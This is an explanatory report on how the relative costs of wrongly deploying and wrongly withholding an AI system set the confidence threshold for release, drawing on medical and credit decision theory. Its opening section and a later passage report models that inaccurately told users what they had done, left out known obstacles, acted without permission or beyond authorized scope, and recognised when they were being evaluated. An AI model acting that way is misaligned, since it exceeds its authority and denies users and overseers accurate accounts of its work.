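# How the costs of wrongly deploying and wrongly withholding an AI system set the confidence needed to deploy it

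## The two ways a deployment decision can go wrong

Someone deciding whether to put an AI system into use rarely knows for certain that it is safe, and so may deploy an unsafe system or withhold a safe one. These errors seldom do equal harm. If an unsafe release would do far more damage than a needless delay, the decision-maker should want strong evidence of safety before deploying. If the two errors would do about equal harm, a better than even chance that the system is safe is enough. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, makes it possible to calculate how much confidence is needed. Doctors deciding whether to treat and juries deciding whether to convict face the same kind of choice.

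### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model did worse than its predecessor on deception and on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes turned to external tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

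OpenAI had advertised the previous Astra model as strong in this respect. After its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) acted against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reported in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model went beyond the authorized target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

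While OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, users went without a model that Zeff reported was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks from start to end without human help. The model's persistence may have been the source of both the benefit and the danger. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story (Beaumont, 2026), described a model that had grown more persistent in completing tasks, a capability OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but some of the obstacles it tries to get past will be limits that somebody set on purpose.

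Beaumont called the decision a delay and Zeff called it a cancellation, and how much users lost depends partly on who is right. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the next Astra model, on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement. Users therefore probably went without the benefits of GPT-6.1 Astra for weeks rather than years.

Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone should debate whether OpenAI was right to halt its rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments by scientists, he compared the company to a carmaker who knows that a vehicle's brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works for a known defect of known seriousness. If OpenAI had been certain that the model was unsafe, it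 would have had nothing to weigh. But Baronchelli also said that the information released so far did not show how likely the model was to cause harm, and Fazl Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, added in the same collection that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Test results are evidence about whether a system is safe, but a developer who relies on them may deploy a model that passes and later misbehaves, or withhold one with poor scores that might have done little damage behind good safeguards.

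### The four outcomes

With two possible actions and two possible states of the world, a deployment decision can end in four ways.

| | The system is in fact safe | The system is in fact unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy** | Correct deployment | Wrong deployment |
| **Withhold** | Wrong withholding | Correct withholding |

The decision-maker has to choose whether to deploy the system without knowing which choice would be wrong. The cost ratio, R, is the cost of a wrong deployment divided by the cost of a wrong withholding. If a wrong deployment would cost $50 million and a wrong withholding $10 million, R is 5.

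Readers need a definition of "safe" to use the table, and it should describe the system itself rather than how its deployment happens to turn out. A car whose brakes fail once in a thousand stops is unsafe even though most journeys in it end well. Similarly, an unsafe AI system may run for months without an accident, so the cost of wrongly deploying it is an average over the things it might do, some of them harmless.

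"Wrong" here describes how a decision turned out, so even a well-reasoned decision can be wrong. Someone who deploys only systems that have a 99% chance of being safe will still deploy an unsafe one about once in a hundred times.

OpenAI's choice belongs in the bottom row, but it is hard to establish which cell, because the model was never released to the public. A wrong deployment tends to come to light through accidents and complaints. Wrongly withholding a model causes no accidents, and the benefits people missed are hard to see, so from outside it looks just like a correct withholding. A regulator who learns only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to grow more cautious over time, whether or not the caution is worthwhile. A company faces the opposite pressure, since it notices lost sales and its rivals' progress even when it cannot tell whether the model it held back was safe.

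With a fixed body of evidence, a decision-maker can reduce wrong deployments only by wrongly withholding more safe systems, and vice versa. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence. Refusing every system prevents all wrong deployments but wrongly withholds every safe system, and accepting every system does the reverse. Between these extremes, requiring more confidence before deployment reduces wrong deployments but increases wrong withholdings.

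### False positives and false negatives

Statisticians call the two errors false positives and false negatives, but which name applies to a wrong deployment depends on the condition being tested for. A false positive wrongly indicates that the condition is present, as when a pregnancy test comes out positive for someone who is not pregnant. A false negative wrongly indicates that it is absent. If an inspector tests systems for safety, an unsafe system that passes is a false positive. Papers that treat "unsafe" as the positive result call a wrong deployment a false negative or a miss, as when a smoke alarm fails to detect a fire.

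| Outcome | "Positive" means "judged safe" | "Positive" means "judged unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deployment | False positive | False negative |
| Wrong withholding | False negative | False positive |
| Correct deployment | True positive | True negative |
| Correct withholding | True negative | True positive |

The rest of this report uses the convention in the middle column. A positive is a judgment that the system is safe, so a wrong deployment is a false positive and a wrong withholding is a false negative. The terms "type I error" and "type II error" have the same problem, because a type I error is the rejection of a true starting hypothesis. A wrong deployment is therefore a type I error if the tester starts by presuming the system unsafe, and a type II error if the tester starts by presuming it safe.

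A second confusion is between the false positive rate, which is the share of unsafe systems that the test passes, and the share of passed systems that are unsafe. Somebody deciding whether to deploy a system that passed needs the second figure, which also depends on how many of the systems tested are unsafe. Suppose a test passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, so that its false positive rate is 10%. If 80 of 100 systems are safe and 20 are unsafe, it passes 72 safe systems and 2 unsafe ones, and under 3% of the passed systems are unsafe. If 20 are safe and 80 are unsafe, it passes 18 safe systems and 8 unsafe ones, and 31% of the passed systems are unsafe, although the false positive rate is still 10%.

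### Confidence, odds and cost

A particular system is either safe or not, so calling it "90% likely to be safe" describes how confident someone is, given what they know. An evaluator is 90% confident if they have no preference between two bets for the same prize: one they win if the system proves safe, and one they win if they draw a white ball at random from an urn of 90 white balls and 10 black ones.

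A model's test score differs from the confidence we should have in the model. GPT-6 Astra's 0% on the scope test does not make it 100% certain to respect limits elsewhere. The gap between score and confidence may also be widening. According to OpenAI's own highlights, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and so treats an unchanged score as a decline. Anyone who shares that expectation should have less confidence in the newer model than in the older one if both get the same score.

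An evaluator's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of 200 systems given a 90% chance of being safe, about 180 should turn out to be safe. A calibrated evaluator can still be uninformative. If nine in ten systems are safe, someone who gives every system a 90% chance of being safe without examining it is calibrated but does not help distinguish the safe systems from the unsafe ones.

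Calibration is also hard to check. Nobody finds out how most withheld systems would have behaved, so the record consists mainly of deployed ones. The record also has to be long to test high levels of confidence. Someone who claims 99.9% confidence should expect one unsafe system in a thousand. But if the true figure were only 99%, a run of 100 deployments would still have no unsafe systems more than a third of the time (0.99^100 is about 0.37). A clean record of that length therefore does little to distinguish 99.9% from 99%, even though the lower figure implies ten times as many unsafe systems.

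Odds express a probability as a ratio. If the probability that a system is safe is p, the odds that it is unsafe are (1 − p):p, so a 90% chance of safety means odds of 1:9 that the system is unsafe. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts the odds back to a probability, in this case 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Odds make differences near certainty easier to see. When the probability of safety rises by 0.9 percentage points, from 99% to 99.9%, the odds that the system is unsafe fall about tenfold, from 1:99 to 1:999.

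The expected cost of an action is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being safe, a wrong deployment costs 50, and a wrong withholding costs 10, in the same unit. Deploying has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50 = 5 and withholding has an expected cost of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so deploying is better. If a wrong deployment instead costs 200, the expected cost of deploying rises to 20 and withholding is better, even though the evidence about the system is the same. The two actions are equally good when a wrong deployment costs 90. Similarly, each ratio of the two costs has a confidence threshold, t, which is the lowest probability of safety at which deploying is at least as good as withholding.

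These costs are measured as what decision theorists call regret, the difference between what the best action would have yielded in the same circumstances and what the chosen action yields. Suppose that deploying a safe system gains 10, deploying an unsafe one loses 50, and withholding either yields 0. Withholding the safe system then has a regret of 10, deploying the unsafe one has a regret of 50, and the two correct decisions have none. Wrongly withholding a system leaves everyone where they were, but it still has regret because the gain from deploying is lost.

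Measuring outcomes by regret does not change which action has the better average. With a 90% chance of safety, deploying yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average and withholding yields 0, an advantage of 4 for deploying. The expected regrets are 5 for deploying and 9 for withholding, which also differ by 4. However, regret excludes any loss that would have happened anyway. If a rival is going to release a dangerous system whatever this decision-maker does, the resulting harm is the same in both rows of the table and cancels out.

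### What the table leaves out

The table lists only two actions, but OpenAI had others. A developer can release a system to a few customers, add safeguards, or keep testing. It can also hold back one model and proceed with another. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a model of the same generation as the one the company had shelved a month earlier. A model withheld from the public can still do harm, since it may overstep its instructions inside the company that built it. Jain's statement, as Beaumont reported it, committed the company to safety in its own testing as well as in the hands of users.

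Two states are also too few. Deception and overreach come in degrees, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed some deception. OpenAI's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as people intend) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Similar inaccurate reporting had helped to keep GPT-6.1 Astra from being released, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it evidently tolerates some of this behavior. Whether a system is safe may also depend on how people use it. Baronchelli noted that testing agents one at a time does not always predict how they will behave together, since the size of the group can change the outcome. A model might therefore belong in the left-hand column when it works alone and in the right-hand column when thousands of copies work together.

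Finally, the table describes a single decision by someone who knows the probabilities, cares only about averages and adds everyone's costs together. But developers decide again with each new model, and the people harmed by a wrong deployment often differ from those who would have profited from a correct one. Later sections start with the simplest case, in which only the two costs and the probability of safety matter, and then relax these assumptions.

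## Deriving the confidence threshold from the cost ratio

Someone who always picks the action with the lower expected cost needs only the cost ratio to find the confidence threshold. The derivation starts by giving each of the four outcomes a utility, a number for how good it is. Utilities can represent money, lives or anything else, provided all four are on the same scale. This section assumes that utility is proportional to the benefit or harm, and a later section on risk aversion drops that assumption.

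### From four utilities to one threshold

Let B be the gain from deploying a safe system rather than withholding it, and H the loss from deploying an unsafe system rather than withholding it. B is then the cost of wrongly withholding a system, measured as regret, and H is the cost of wrongly deploying one, so the cost ratio is R = H/B.

If the system has probability p of being safe, deploying it gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, compared with withholding it. Deploying is therefore at least as good as withholding when

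pB ≥ (1 − p)H.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)B gives p/(1 − p) ≥ R, so the odds that the system is safe must be at least R to 1. The two sides are equal at the confidence threshold:

t = H/(H + B) = R/(1 + R).

With the earlier costs of 50 for a wrong deployment and 10 for a wrong withholding, the cost ratio R is 5 and the confidence threshold t is 5/6, or about 83%. A system with an 80% chance of being safe is therefore below the threshold. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same rule to releasing AI models.

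Solving for R instead gives R = t/(1 − t). A company that deploys whenever it is at least 95% confident is treating a wrong deployment as 19 times as costly as a wrong withholding, even if it never considered the ratio.

Setting the threshold requires both costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes an exercise in which a language model must choose whether to act but is at first given the cost of only one error. The correct response is to say which cost is missing. Given a cost of 20 for a false alarm and 80 for a miss, the model can then calculate that it should act if the event is at least 20% likely.

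### Cutoffs near certainty

| Cost ratio (R) | Confidence threshold (t) | Highest acceptable chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 in 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

R has to quadruple to raise the threshold from 50% to 80%. It has to grow about tenfold to raise the threshold from 99% to 99.9%, matching the tenfold fall in the odds that the system is unsafe.

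If 1,000 systems each have a 99.9% chance of being safe, about 999 are safe and one is unsafe. Someone who is indifferent between deploying them all and withholding them all considers one wrong deployment as bad as 999 wrong withholdings. Someone with a 99% threshold considers it only as bad as 99.

No finite cost ratio gives a threshold of 100%. A developer who insists on complete certainty is either giving no weight to the benefits of deployment or treating the harm as infinitely bad. Since testing almost never provides that certainty, the developer would release almost nothing.

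Small differences between very low thresholds also imply large differences in the cost ratio, so guidelines that look close together can rest on quite different value judgments. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement over tamoxifen, a drug used to prevent breast cancer. An older standard recommended it above a cancer risk of 1.66%, while the US Preventive Services Task Force now uses 3%. By the formula, a missed case is about 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment under the older standard, and about 32 times as bad under the newer one.

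### Why only differences count

Because the threshold depends on B and H, which are differences between outcomes, many different tables of utilities lead to the same decisions. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, pointed out that multiplying every entry by the same positive number only changes the unit, as when a company switches from dollars to cents. Adding the same number to every entry only changes the baseline.

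Adding the same number to both entries for one state of the world also leaves the threshold unchanged. In the earlier example, deploying a safe system gains 10, deploying an unsafe one loses 50, and withholding yields 0. If the company will have to spend 20 repairing an unsafe system whether or not it deploys the system, the outcomes in that state become −70 and −20. They still differ by 50, so the threshold stays at 83%.

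A cost that comes with only one of the two actions changes the threshold. If deploying any system costs 2 in customer support, B falls to 8 and H rises to 52, so R is 6.5 and the threshold rises to about 87%.

If correct decisions also have costs, B and H are found by subtraction. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. Approving a legitimate purchase earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. For a $100 purchase, B is $2 + $20 = $22 and H is $100 + $20 = $120, so the bank should approve if it is at least 85% confident that the purchase is legitimate. For a $1,000 purchase, B is $40 and H is $1,020, so the threshold is 96%. The bank should therefore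 refuse some large purchases that are very probably legitimate. By the same reasoning, an AI system may be fit for one use but not for another with higher stakes, even if it is equally likely to be safe in both.

The formula works only if B and H are both positive. Elkan calls these the "reasonableness" conditions. If deploying is no better than withholding when the system is safe, and worse when it is unsafe, the decision-maker should never deploy and does not need to estimate any probability. If deploying is better in both states, they should always deploy. If B and H are both negative, somebody has probably swapped the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

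### When a cost table is incoherent

Elkan also warned against measuring entries in the same cost table from different baselines. His example is the German credit dataset, a set of loan applications published by the Statlog research project. Its cost table lists 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing any applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so the two entries for refusal, 1 and 0, should be equal.

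If the bank meets one applicant of each of the four kinds, it gains 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. If it makes four good loans instead, it gains 4, a difference of 8. The costs in the table add up to 6 in the first case and 0 in the second, so they understate the difference by 2.

The table still leads to the right decisions because its entries are regrets. Subtracting 1 from both entries for applicants who would repay turns it into a coherent table of cash losses, with −1 for lending to them and 0 for refusing them. This leaves the difference between lending and refusing unchanged, so the bank should still lend when it is at least 5/6 confident of repayment. Regret is therefore suitable for choosing an action, but a company's total regret over many decisions does not show how much money it made or lost.

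Counting the same benefit twice leads to wrong decisions. Suppose an analyst enters the profit of 10 from a safe system once as a gain from deploying it and again as a loss from withholding it. B rises from 10 to 20, R falls from 5 to 2.5, and the threshold falls from 83% to 71%.

### The treatment threshold of 1975

The formula became well known in medicine through a 1975 article by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They considered a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure the patient has the disease. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the model's assumptions: the patient has one disease or none, an effective treatment exists, and treatment has a finite benefit for patients with the disease and a finite cost for patients without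 it.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Multiplying the top and bottom by H gives H/(H + B), which is the deployment formula with "treat" in place of "deploy" and "has the disease" in place of "is safe". The two thresholds often differ because the stakes are different. If a treatment helps the sick four times as much as it harms the healthy, the doctor should give it to anyone with at least a 20% chance of having the disease. If a wrong deployment is four times as costly as a wrong withholding, the developer needs at least 80% confidence that the system is safe.

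In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended the model to cases where a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. A later section covers these cases.

Few doctors took up the 1975 method outside teaching. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, blame the need to put a number on every cost beforehand. They suggest starting from the probability and asking what cost ratio would justify treatment. In one of their cases, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be worthwhile only if failing to treat her were at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is that much worse, and recommend waiting.

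If evaluators are 97% confident that a system is safe, the odds are about 32 to 1, so the developer should deploy it unless wrongly deploying it would cost more than about 32 times as much as wrongly withholding it. People who cannot agree on the size of either cost may still agree that the cost ratio is well above or well below 32.

The 1975 model also assumes that probabilities and utilities are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a new blood clot. The risk of the event then enters the calculation twice.

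An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a defect, and the defect has a 50% chance of causing an accident that costs 100. Deploying a defective system then costs 50 on average, so the expected cost of deploying this system is 0.1 × 50 = 5. A developer who takes "unsafe" to mean "going to cause an accident" would put the probability that the system is unsafe at 5%. Multiplying that 5% by the average cost of 50 gives 2.5, half the correct figure, because both the 5% and the 50 already include the chance that the defect causes no accident.

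### A threshold as an exchange rate

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the treatment threshold to compare diagnostic tests. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain the method with the example of a wine importer who buys in euros, sells in dollars and needs an exchange rate to calculate profit. A doctor who orders biopsies likewise needs an exchange rate between cancers found and unnecessary biopsies. If the doctor would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, each cancer found is worth nine unnecessary biopsies, and the threshold is a 10% risk of cancer. A doctor willing to do up to 20 has a threshold of 5%.

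The net benefit of a testing policy is the number of true positives minus t/(1 − t) times the number of false positives. For AI systems, t/(1 − t) is R, so the net benefit is the number of safe systems deployed minus R times the number of unsafe ones deployed.

Suppose R is 9 and a developer uses the test from the previous section, which passes 72 of 80 safe systems and 2 of 20 unsafe ones. Deploying the systems that pass has a net benefit of 72 − 9 × 2 = 54, compared with 80 − 9 × 20 = −100 for deploying all 100 and 0 for deploying none. But if only 20 of the 100 systems are safe, the test passes 18 safe and 8 unsafe ones. Deploying those has a net benefit of 18 − 9 × 8 = −54, so the developer would do better to deploy nothing.

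*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple way to check this. Acting on a positive result is better than never acting if the share of positive results that are correct exceeds the threshold, which here is 90%. Of the systems that pass, 97% are safe in the first group but only 69% in the other.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so that people with different values can each find their best policy. Vickers and colleagues describe 100 men, of whom 25 have dangerous cancers. Using a new blood marker, doctors would biopsy 72 of the men and find 22 of the cancers. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying everyone is slightly better than relying on the marker, with a net benefit of 16.7 cancers per 100 men against 16.4. Above about 11%, relying on the marker is better. The best policy therefore depends on how bad a missed cancer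 is compared with an unnecessary biopsy.

Two people can use the same threshold and quote different ratios. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* interprets a 5% threshold as meaning that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. In *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007) use 5% as the smallest reduction in risk that would persuade a patient to accept treatment. They put the ratio at about 20 because they count the side effects for everyone treated, including the patients who benefit.

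The same ambiguity arises with AI. Of 20 systems that each have a 95% chance of being safe, about 19 are safe and one is not. If the unsafe one would also have been useful, withholding all 20 gives up the benefits of 20 systems. A developer with a 95% threshold could then describe the harm from an unsafe system as 20 times the benefit of a safe one, or as 19 times after subtracting the unsafe system's own benefit. In the formula t = R/(1 + R), R is the net figure, 19.

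### Inferring the ratio from past decisions

The inverse formula can also be used to estimate a cost ratio from a decision-maker's choices. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, did this for language models deciding whether patients needed emergency care. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed it and, separately, for a recommendation. Then they found the cost ratio that best explained the recommendations, given the model's own probabilities. If a model recommends emergency care whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 11, for example, the implied cost of a missed emergency is ten times that of an unnecessary visit. This method recovers only the ratio, because doubling both costs would leave every decision unchanged.

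When Yamin and colleagues did not specify a ratio, the ratios implied by the models' recommendations varied widely, even between settings of the same model. When told how much worse one error was than the other, most of the more capable models changed their recommendations in the right direction, although the Claude models changed theirs less than instructed. A hospital that deploys such a model without stating a ratio therefore uses a ratio that nobody chose.

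The study started from another research team's finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, identified only 48% of emergencies while wrongly referring about 10% of other cases. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this to a badly chosen tradeoff between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary visit, it identified roughly 50% more emergencies without more unnecessary referrals. But lowering a threshold normally increases both the emergencies identified and the unnecessary referrals, so the threshold cannot be the whole explanation. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service missed more emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict, even at the same false-alarm rate.

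The method would also work on a developer's release record, but only if the developer's stated probabilities were calibrated. Suppose a developer releases systems only when it claims at least 99% confidence that they are safe, but systems at that cutoff are safe 95% of the time. Its stated threshold implies a cost ratio of 99, but it is acting as if the ratio were 19.

### What a wrong threshold costs

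Suppose R is 19, so that the correct threshold is 95%, and a system has a 90% chance of being safe. Taking the cost of one wrong withholding as the unit, deploying has an expected cost of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 and withholding has an expected cost of 0.9. Someone who deploys because they use a threshold of 90% therefore loses 1.0 on average by choosing the worse action. The loss depends on how far the probability is from the correct threshold:

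| Chance that the system is safe | Expected cost of deploying | Expected cost of withholding | Loss from choosing the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.50 | 0.50 | 9.00 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 94% | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 96% | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The loss equals (1 + R) times the distance between p and t, or 0.2 here for each percentage point, so the choice makes little difference when p is close to the threshold.

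Another reason a slightly wrong threshold does little damage is that it changes the decision only for systems whose probability of being safe lies between the wrong threshold and the right one. Suppose the right threshold is 95% and there are 200 systems with probabilities spread evenly from 80% to 100%. A threshold of 90% leads to the wrong choice for 50 of them, at an average loss of 0.5, or 25 in total. A threshold of 92.5% leads to the wrong choice for 25 of them, at an average loss of 0.25, or about 6 in total. Halving the error in the threshold reduces the total loss to a quarter.

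A large error in the threshold is costly, and a developer can easily make one by default. Flores and colleagues show that judging a classifier by its accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, assumes that both kinds of wrong answer cost the same. In their survey of papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, used in more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers. A developer who chose a release policy for its accuracy would deploy any system with a better than even chance of being safe. With R at 19, the expected cost of a single such deployment could exceed that of withholding by up to 9 times the cost of a wrong withholding.

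Overestimating R has a smaller worst-case loss per decision than underestimating it. If the true ratio is 19 and a developer uses half that, the threshold falls to about 90.5% and the loss on one decision can reach 0.9. If the developer uses twice the true ratio, the threshold rises to about 97.4% and the loss cannot exceed 0.5. No overestimate can lead to a loss above 1 per decision, because the worst outcome is withholding a safe system. Erring on the side of caution can still lead to a larger total loss. If most of the systems a developer considers have a 95% to 99% chance of being safe, a threshold that is too high will affect many more decisions than one that is too low, and many small losses can add up to more than a few large ones.

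Decision-makers can also act without knowing the exact ratio. If everyone agrees that R is between 9 and 19, the threshold is between 90% and 95%. Wherever R falls in that range, they should deploy a system with a 97% chance of being safe and withhold one with an 85% chance. They need a more precise estimate of the two costs only if the chance that the system is safe falls between 90% and 95%. Even then, the wrong choice loses, on average, at most the cost of one wrong withholding.

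## Deciding what the two errors cost, and to whom

People who accept the formula for the threshold can still disagree widely about the two costs that go into it. They may count different losses, compare the system with different alternatives, or care about different people.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced AI models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development. If those models would have been safe, the loss from the pause depends on how long it lasts and what people use instead. The harm avoided if they would have been unsafe depends partly on whether another company releases something equally dangerous in the meantime.

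### What belongs in each cost

Estimating the cost of a wrong deployment starts with severity, meaning how many people an unsafe system would harm and how badly. The simplest approach is to weight accidents in proportion to the number of deaths, so one that kills 100 people is ten times as bad as one that kills 10. Some regulators give large accidents more weight than that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the Dutch nuclear authority, which accepts a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. The larger accident kills ten times as many people but has to be a hundred times rarer, so each death in it counts ten times as much.

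Being able to withdraw an unsafe system limits how long it does harm. Suppose such a system does $2 million of damage a week and its developer needs five weeks to notice and withdraw it. A wrong deployment then costs $10 million. If the developer has instead published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw them, and two years of use would do $208 million of damage. If wrongly withholding either system costs $10 million, the confidence needed to deploy is 50% for the system the developer can withdraw and 95% for the one it cannot.

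The cost of wrongly withholding a system depends on how long people go without its benefits. Suppose a safe system would be worth $10 million a week and an unsafe one would do $1 billion of damage. Delaying a safe system for seven weeks costs $70 million, so R, the ratio of the damage to the missed benefit, is about 14 and the confidence threshold is 93%. Cancelling a safe system that people would have used for three years costs about $1.56 billion, which makes R about 0.64 and the threshold 39%. A developer who is 80% confident should therefore delay rather than deploy, but should deploy if the only alternative is to cancel. This assumes that the developer uses the seven weeks to find and fix any defect, since otherwise the delay only postpones the harm.

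Developers can also change the costs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risks from AI development depends on what developers and governments do, so the chance of disaster is not fixed. Safeguards that halve the harm from an unsafe system, without making a safe one less useful, also halve R. If R was 99, the threshold falls from 99% to 98%. Releasing the system to only a tenth of its users may leave R unchanged, because it can reduce the harm and the benefit by the same proportion.

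### What would have happened without the system

Both costs are differences, so they depend on what would have happened without the system. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) illustrates how easily people forget this, using the case of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. In September 2023, a report found that Cruise's taxis in San Francisco had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven cars offering a similar service. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. California withdrew the company's license, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere and gave up on them about a year later.

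Lehner and Yeo call such an event a counterfactual miss, an error that would not have happened if a human had made the decision. Accidents that the taxi avoided but a human driver would have caused are counterfactual hits, and nobody sees them. If the safety figures were right, taking the taxis off the road prevented a rare kind of accident but led to more accidents overall.

The main example is a clinic that could use AI to help read scans for cancer. The numbers are invented, but they show how patients and the clinic can reach opposite conclusions. Of every 1,000 patients, doctors working alone miss 55 cancers and raise 180 false alarms. With the AI, they miss 40 and raise 160. They find 25 cancers they would have missed without the AI but miss 10 they would have found, a net improvement of 15.

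The clinic gets blamed for those 10. A missed cancer often leads to a review, so Lehner and Yeo assume that 80% of the misses due to the AI come to light, compared with 1% of the cancers found thanks to it. They give each outcome a value for the clinic and add a penalty of 30 for each miss that a review attributes to the AI. Without the penalty and some smaller adjustments of the same kind, the average value per patient rises from 0.18 to 0.40 when the clinic adopts the AI. With them, it falls to 0.15, so the clinic is better off refusing a tool that would help its patients. This result depends heavily on the size of the penalty, since adoption would be worthwhile for the clinic at anything below about 26.

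How the clinic uses the AI also matters. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, the doctors accept the AI's high-confidence findings of cancer but never rely on it to rule cancer out. The AI then causes almost no missed cancers, and both the patients and the clinic benefit.

The baseline is hard to estimate, even for people with no stake in the answer. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overestimate how well they would have done without the AI, partly from general overconfidence and partly from hindsight, since an error looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. A decision-maker who relies on such estimates will exaggerate the AI's harms and understate its benefits, and so will set R too high. Measured error rates for people working without the system are a better guide.

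### Asking how many errors are tolerable

Few people can say directly what a missed cancer costs, but many can say how many errors of one kind they would accept to avoid one of the other. Lehner and Yeo suggest asking whether a doctor would accept one cancer missed because of the AI if it led to three others being found, and if not, whether four would be enough. The cost ratio is the number at which the doctor's answer changes from no to yes.

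*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* applies this to surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. If finding one cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations, surgeons should operate when the risk of cancer is at least 1/(1 + 16) = 1/17, or about 6%. Operating corresponds to deploying, so an unnecessary operation is a wrong deployment and a missed cancer is a wrong withholding. R is therefore 1/16, and R/(1 + R) gives the same threshold of 1/17.

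A full table of costs gives the same result. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which treating a patient who has the disease costs 15, because treatment is unpleasant and does not always work. Treating a healthy patient costs 5, missing the disease costs 95, and leaving a healthy patient alone costs nothing. A needless treatment is therefore 5 worse than the correct decision, and a missed case is 95 − 15 = 80 worse, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80) = 1/17, or about 5.9%. Forgetting to subtract the 15 would give 5/(5 + 95) = 5%.

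For AI systems, R is the largest number of safe systems someone would hold back to keep one unsafe system off the market. If their answer is 16, the threshold is 16/17, or about 94%. They can check the answer by reversing the question. Someone who answered 16 should refuse to release one unsafe system in order to release 10 safe ones, but should agree in order to release 20. If they would refuse even for 100, they have not yet settled on a ratio.

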